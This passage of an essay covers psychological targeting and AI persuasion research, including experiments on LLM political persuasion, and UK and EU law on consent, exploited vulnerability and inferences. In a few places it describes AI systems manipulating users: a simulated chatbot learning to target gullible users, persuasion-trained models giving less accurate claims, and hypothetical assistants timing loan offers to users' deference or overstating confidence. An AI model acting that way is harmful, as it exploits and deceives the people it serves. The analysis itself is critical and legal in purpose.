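*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known field evidence for targeting people by personality. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected people who had liked pages popular with extraverts or introverts. They showed them advertisements for a beauty retailer. The version written for extraverts was about dancing as if no one were watching, and the version written for introverts was about beauty not having to shout.

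People who saw the version that matched their group were about one and a half times as likely to buy something. The campaign reached more than three million people and led to 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 people. Raising such a low rate by half is worth money to a retailer, but it is weak evidence that the advertisement could change any particular woman's mind.

Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) raised a more basic problem in a published reply, *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected who within each audience saw which advertisement, favouring people it predicted would respond. If it selected likelier buyers for the matched versions, those versions would sell more even if matching had no effect. Matz and colleagues answered that this was very unlikely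 to explain their results. Random assignment of individuals would have settled the question, and it is the main advantage of the later experiments.

### How much a profile adds

Language models made it easy to write a different message for each person, so researchers could test personalisation on a large scale. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the reader's demographic and political details. The messages changed people's views, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive overall than the untailored ones.

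A much larger study produced similar results a year later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They tested personalisation both by giving the model information about the participant and by training it to personalise, and on average this added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Training the model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, had larger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

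One experiment had a different result. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debater in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without those facts, it did not significantly outperform the human debaters.

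The two versions of GPT-4 may be almost equally persuasive even though one beat people significantly and the other narrowly failed to, so this result doesn't show that the facts made the difference. A study with 77,000 participants can also measure a small difference far more precisely than one with 900. The best current estimate is that knowing someone's background makes a political message or conversation slightly more persuasive.

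That is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot with no profile still reads what the user types and can answer that person's objections. The experiments measured what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the user, and a conversation can reveal more than a list of demographic facts. The experiments also show that a persuader may not need to know much about the user. Li and Yin's explanations changed decisions without any information about the participant either.

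An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. If personalisation moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, which is in line with what the largest study found. Nobody has shown that such a group exists, and the same average could come from a tiny effect on everyone. But an average this small doesn't rule out the kind of minority that Williams and colleagues simulated.

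### Knowing the person and knowing the moment

Age, party, extraversion and susceptibility to expert opinion change slowly, if at all, as does most of the information these experiments gave the persuader. The worry behind the Facebook reports was that software could tell when a particular person is easier to influence than usual. An experiment in which a profile adds little provides almost no evidence about this, because the profile would be the same whether the person was having a good day or a bad one.

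An invented example with two shoppers illustrates the difference. A shopping app sends them discount offers, and its software flags some moments as promising, perhaps because the user is scrolling late at night. The software flags a fifth of all moments for each person. The table shows how many percentage points an offer adds to each person's chance of buying.

| | At flagged moments | At other moments | Average |
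|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Priya | 14 | 4 | 6 |

A profile based on averages would rate Omar and Priya as equally susceptible. The average is all there is to know about Omar's susceptibility, so the flag is useless for him, but it identifies the moments when an offer works more than three times as well on Priya.

To find out whether a flag works as it does for Priya, the company has to randomise the offer at both kinds of moment and compare the same people with themselves:

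extra susceptibility = (purchases with offer − purchases without) when flagged − (purchases with offer − purchases without) at other times

Comparing flagged people with unflagged people, as in the charity example, can't separate the two cases, because the flagged group might consist of people who are always easy to persuade.

Health researchers already run experiments of this kind, called *micro-randomised trials*. Predrag Klasnja, Shawna Smith and colleagues (2019) describe one in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*. Up to five times a day for six weeks, an app randomly either sent each of 44 adults a suggestion to move or sent nothing. At the start, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about two thirds, but the effect faded over the weeks. The participants' personalities presumably didn't change in that time, so they most likely became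 less susceptible to the messages because they got used to them.

Such a trial can show that a flag works for a group, but showing that it works for one person is much harder. Suppose Priya buys something at 10% of flagged moments without an offer and 24% with one. To detect that difference reliably from her data alone, the company would need about 110 flagged moments with an offer and 110 without. At one flagged moment a day, this would take more than seven months, and Priya might be less susceptible by then. In practice, the company would have to base most of its estimate of her state at 11 o'clock tonight on data from other customers who behave like her.

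Of the studies described here, the game with two squares comes nearest to exploiting a passing state in real people. The adversary tracked each player's choices and placed its rewards according to its prediction of that player's next choice. But the researchers didn't run the same game with an adversary that didn't track individual players, so we don't know how much the tracking contributed. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, report from simulations that a few well-timed errors in an AI's advice can do more damage than frequent ones, because frequent errors make people stop relying on it. The simulated people behaved according to the researchers' own theory, so this prediction still needs testing.

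A fair test is difficult for researchers outside a company because they would have to try to influence people at what may be their weakest moments. An ethics board might allow this for reminders to take a walk, but probably not for offers of loans or bets. A company that already randomises when it sends offers doesn't face that obstacle. Its logs may already contain all the data it needs, and it could analyse them without telling its customers.

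## What the law says about consent, inference and exploited vulnerability

A company that uses its logs in this way needs a legal basis for processing its customers' data. For marketing emails and advertising cookies, that basis is usually consent. The company can record that a customer ticked a box, but it can't observe whether the customer understood the request or felt able to refuse. In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, English judges had to decide whether valid consent depends on those unobserved facts.

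### The gambler who clicked "accept"

RTM, whose name the courts withhold, describes himself as a recovering gambling addict. In 2017 and 2018 he bet with Sky Betting and Gaming, a brand run by Bonne Terre and Hestview. Sky Betting placed cookies on his devices, profiled him and sent him marketing emails, on average two a day according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). RTM sued, arguing that this was unlawful and had made him gamble and lose more. The companies replied that he had consented.

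Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for RTM in the High Court in January 2025. CMS's *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling*, a law firm's summary of the case, sets out the three parts of her test:

1. Did the customer really agree, in his own mind?
2. If not, was that his own free choice? Someone who can't be bothered to read the terms has still chosen not to read them.
3. In either case, does the company's evidence of consent meet a minimum standard?

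The judge found that RTM had not subjectively consented, because he had clicked "accept and close" without thinking and had not read the terms. She also found that his gambling problem meant the choice was not free. She accepted that he had the legal capacity to consent, and that he wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. But she thought his consent was part of his compulsion, so wanting the emails did not make that consent valid.

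In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), decided on 21 April, the Court of Appeal overturned her decision. It held that a company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this act was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court decides both points from what passed between the company and the customer and from the structure of their relationship. Lord Justice Warby, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Cookies* (2026), described consent as "an outward signal of the data subject's inner sentiments", and the company does not have to prove what those sentiments were.

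Two people who tick the same clearly worded box have both consented, even if one read the terms and the other was hurrying to place a bet. Neither would have consented if the company had ticked the box for them in advance, so companies can still fail the test. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 for setting advertising cookies before visitors had agreed to them, according to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026).

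Sky Betting and the ICO had suggested a compromise in which a customer's vulnerability could affect consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The judges rejected this too. PPC Land's *UK Court of Appeal rewrites consent rules for gambling marketing* lists seven reasons. One is that a court would have to investigate two minds instead of one, asking whether the customer had a condition that impaired his consent and whether the company knew. Another is that companies would have to prove negatives. Under current law, a gambler's consent can be valid even if the company knows he is addicted.

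The judges also found the trial unfair, because RTM had never argued for the three-part test and Sky Betting had too little chance to answer it. They corrected a point about the data, saying that Sky Betting had not used cookies to produce the emails RTM complained about and had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions.

### What the courts still have to decide

The appeal judges sent the case back to the High Court but at first reserved two questions: whether RTM's opt-in of 26 July 2017 met the objective test, and whether the consent screens Sky Betting introduced in 2018 were good enough. Lopez (2026), a partner at the firm that represented Sky Betting, reports in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that the judges later decided RTM had validly consented to direct marketing and sent everything else to a different High Court judge. RTM's claims that the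 company processed his data unfairly and broke other data protection principles remain undecided.

RTM then asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, which it granted in part on 28 September 2026. The UK Supreme Court's case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues: whether consent has subjective elements, when an appeal court may decide a point without hearing one side on it, and when it may send a case to a new judge. The summary doesn't specify which of these the permission covers. The objective test is the law for now, but the Supreme Court may reconsider it.

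Even if the test survives, vulnerability can matter in other ways. Data protection law requires processing to be fair as well as lawful. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Warby suggested that it might be unfair to process someone's data when the company knew, or should have known, that something had overborne their will. He also said that if customers tell a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their consent might not be "unambiguous". These remarks do not bind other courts because they were not needed to decide the appeal.

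| What the company knows | Effect on consent | Could the processing be unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it had no reason to know | None | Probably not because of vulnerability |
| It should have recognised the problem from its data | None | Arguably |
| The customer has disclosed the problem | The consent may not be "unambiguous" | Arguably |

Companies can sometimes process personal data without consent by relying on their "legitimate interests", but Sky Betting's lawyers accepted at trial that a gambling company can't rely on these to market to a known problem gambler.

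### Whether companies can see into minds

Certainty is the best argument for the objective test. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2026) quotes Warby as reasoning that under the High Court's test, no system for obtaining consent could guarantee compliance, because any user might have an addiction that the company "does not and cannot know" about. Collins Rice had recognised this risk. Information Rights and Wrongs' *“Consent” must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal* quotes her calling it "ultimately ineradicable", since some of the relevant information is private and should stay that way. She was willing to leave the risk with the company, but the appeal judges thought the legislature was unlikely to have intended rules that nobody could be sure of following.

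But companies that say they can't know what their customers are thinking often try to predict what they will do. According to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, evidence in the case showed that Sky Betting kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. It used them to build "propensity models", including one that predicted which customers who bet outside matches would also bet during them. Marketing staff used this prediction to find customers likely to respond to encouragement. To improve its offers, the company could also flag customers with "abnormally high activity" in a game.

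This is good evidence that Sky Betting could predict behaviour, but weaker evidence that it knew who was addicted. A model that identifies people who will probably bet during a match will include many football fans who have no gambling problem. The company could have trained a model to predict gambling problems instead, since account data predict scores on problem-gambling questionnaires fairly well. The High Court did not find that Sky Betting had grounds to know about RTM's problem.

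*Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025) shows how hard it can be to prove that a company should have known about a customer's gambling problem. Gibson lost more than £1.4 million on Betfair's exchange over ten years. He hid his problem, called himself a multi-millionaire and showed Betfair evidence of a large property portfolio. The trial judge found that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler, and that it would have been very difficult to identify a problem gambler from data alone. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2025. The trial judge's finding concerned what Betfair could have known between 2009 and 2019, under rules the judge called relatively undemanding, so a claim about today's methods might end differently.

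The certainty argument is strongest when a customer opens an account, because the company has no record of their behaviour yet, and much weaker after two years and several thousand bets. Fairness is probably a better rule than consent then, because it applies for as long as the company uses the data. Asking what the company should have known also stops it from protecting itself by refusing to look.

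### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act deals with influence more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned two practices, even if the user has consented to the processing of their data. Every element in a column must be present:

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
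| What happens to behaviour | The system materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have | The system materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company can break the law without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour. The European Commission (2025) explains the elements of the prohibition in its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which don't bind courts.

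Under the guidelines, a technique is manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aims to do so, for example by exploiting their biases or psychological weaknesses. The guidelines don't require a human to have intended this, and they recognise that a system can learn to manipulate people because manipulation earns it good feedback. The word "purposefully" therefore doesn't seem to exclude the simulated chatbot that learnt to target gullible users without anyone asking it to.

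Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerabilities, covers fewer states than its wording may suggest. Under the guidelines, being over-indebted or temporarily unemployed can count as a specific economic situation. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. By the same reasoning, being tired, undecided or inclined to defer to a chatbot wouldn't count. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). A gambling disorder might qualify as a disability if it is a lasting impairment, but neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this.

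**Material distortion.** The distortion has to be substantial. Ordinary persuasion is allowed, and under the Act's recitals, common, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. In practice, the best evidence would come from comparing what people do with and without the technique, which is the same experiment needed to measure susceptibility.

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial, and small harms can add up over time. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

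#### An offer and a warning

Suppose a budgeting assistant detects that a user has stopped checking its answers and chooses that moment to offer a €5,000 loan at a very high interest rate. The technique is probably manipulative, because the software hides the reason for the timing and makes the offer when the user is least likely to examine it. The company would reply that all advertisers try to choose a good moment.

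The assistant's logs might show whether the timing distorted users' behaviour. If users accepted the loan offer 10 percentage points more often at flagged moments than at others, as with the shopping app's offers to Priya, about ten in every 100 flagged offers would produce a loan only because of the timing. A loan significantly harms someone who can't afford the repayments, so Article 5(1)(a) probably prohibits the practice. Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't apply to deference alone, but it might if the assistant selected people because they were already in debt.

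If the offer were for a €10 phone case, Article 5 almost certainly wouldn't apply, however well the timing worked. EU consumer law might still apply, because it forbids unfair practices that materially distort people's purchases and doesn't require significant harm.

The assistant could also use the same prediction to display, "You haven't opened the loan terms. Do you want to read them first?" Article 5 doesn't prohibit this, because it helps the user make an informed decision and makes harm less likely. According to the guidelines, Article 5 even allows a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm.

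The EU AI Act doesn't automatically prohibit misleading people for their own good. An assistant that overstates its confidence to make doctors follow good advice uses a deceptive technique, but it breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if significant harm is reasonably likely. Such harm seems quite possible in medicine.

In these examples, Article 5 restricts how a company uses a prediction rather than the prediction itself. One exception is Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, which include the way someone types but not what they write. Hana's employer therefore couldn't use her typing rhythm to detect frustration for a performance review. A deference detector probably falls outside the ban because deference isn't an emotion.

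### Who controls an inference

Data protection law applies to the inference itself. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, a score of "probably deferring" attached to Hana's account is personal data, even if it is wrong. She can generally ask for a copy. If the company used the score for direct marketing, she could also require it to stop.

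Article 9 of the GDPR protects some personal data more strictly, including data about health and sexual orientation. A company needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, to process it. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests and name his spouse or partner. Part of the declaration would appear online. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data.

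The same reasoning could make a betting record health data if it reveals a gambling disorder. It is hard to decide how reliable the deduction has to be. In 2024, the Court held in case C-21/23 that orders from an online pharmacy are health data even though customers may be buying for somebody else, so the deduction doesn't have to be certain. But neither case involved a statistical prediction from hundreds of weak signals. Phone-location data predicted depression only slightly better than chance in a national sample. If a prediction that weak is enough, nearly every record of daily life is health data. Otherwise, the courts have to set a threshold. British courts can consider both judgments but don't have to follow them, because the Court issued them after Brexit took effect.

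Deference, indecision and openness to persuasion are not on Article 9's list. A company that works out when Priya is easiest to sell to may therefore face fewer restrictions than one that records her trade union membership, which is on the list.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that the law gives people too little control over what others infer about them. The right to correct personal data works well for a misspelt name. It is harder to apply to a prediction, because Hana can't easily show what the correct value would have been. For inferences that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions, they propose that companies should have to justify in advance:

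- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the purpose;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. Hana could do so without having to prove what she was thinking. Her employer would have to explain why the speed of her pasting indicates anything about her judgement, and provide evidence such as tests with planted errors.

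"Reasonable" is open to dispute, and companies would probably say that revealing their methods exposes trade secrets. The third requirement, accuracy, doesn't prevent exploitation. A flag that reliably identified Priya's weakest moments would meet it, so only the first two requirements could stop a company from using the flag to sell to her.

The proposal isn't law, but the courts have moved a little towards it. Case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a claim of trade secrecy doesn't automatically defeat this right. The ruling covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't apply to a well-timed discount.

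### New rules on design, companions and age

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act might close some of these gaps. The Commission held a consultation in 2025 that covered addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could become law.

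American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including reminders to take a break. These duties mostly depend on what users say or what the company already knows. The first draft of China's rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, would have gone much further by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service.

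Age rules can also lead companies to infer more. Early in 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can correct this by verifying their age, for example with a selfie, but this is somewhat inconvenient and means giving up some privacy. By contrast, under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must not show advertisements based on profiling when they are reasonably certain that a user is a minor, but this duty doesn't require them to process extra personal data to find out.

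### Whether protection requires profiling

Some protections don't require a company to infer who is vulnerable. It can remind everyone to take a break, limit everyone's deposits or stop sending offers after midnight, although people who don't need these measures have to put up with them. Other protections can begin when a customer speaks up, as when a gambler excludes himself or tells the company he is addicted.

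These measures would still miss customers like Ewa, who deposits again within minutes of losing and never asks for help. To find her early, someone has to look for that pattern. Britain's current gambling code requires online operators to monitor spending, time and betting behaviour for signs of harm, and to stop marketing to customers who show strong signs. A breach of the code doesn't by itself give a customer a right to compensation, as the Court of Appeal noted in Gibson's case, but the Gambling Commission can act against the company's licence.

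Privacy law leaves room for this kind of monitoring. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 allows companies, under strict conditions, to process health data without consent to protect the finances of adults who are less able to do so themselves because of illness or disability. The sharper conflict is over the company's other uses of the result. Heavy losses that alert the safer gambling team to possible harm also make the customer valuable to the marketing team. Gibson's lawyers said that his VIP manager at Betfair received regular reports of which of the manager's customers had the biggest daily losses.

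The GDPR's rule of *purpose limitation* is meant to keep these uses separate. A company that collects data for one purpose can't freely reuse them for an incompatible one, so it isn't allowed to flag Ewa to protect her and then use the flag to choose her next bonus. This is hard to enforce from outside the company because the protection and marketing teams can both start from the same deposit records. It would help if the marketing team received only an instruction not to contact her, without the score or the reason, though they would still learn something from the instruction.

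A duty based on what a company "should have known" could encourage it to investigate everyone. The appeal judges avoided this problem for consent by making the company's knowledge irrelevant, but it would return if courts took up Warby's suggestion about fairness. A sensible limit would be to make companies check for signs of harm in the data they already use for marketing, without requiring them to collect more. Sky Betting would then have to look for danger signs in its 500 data points but wouldn't have to buy its customers' phone locations. Because most flags for a rare state can be wrong, the first response should be mild, such as pausing offers rather than closing the account.

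That limit suits companies that already profile their customers, but it does less for users of services that keep little data. A chatbot that deletes each conversation can still respond to someone who says they want to die, but it would have to keep a history to detect that someone has talked to nobody else for a month.
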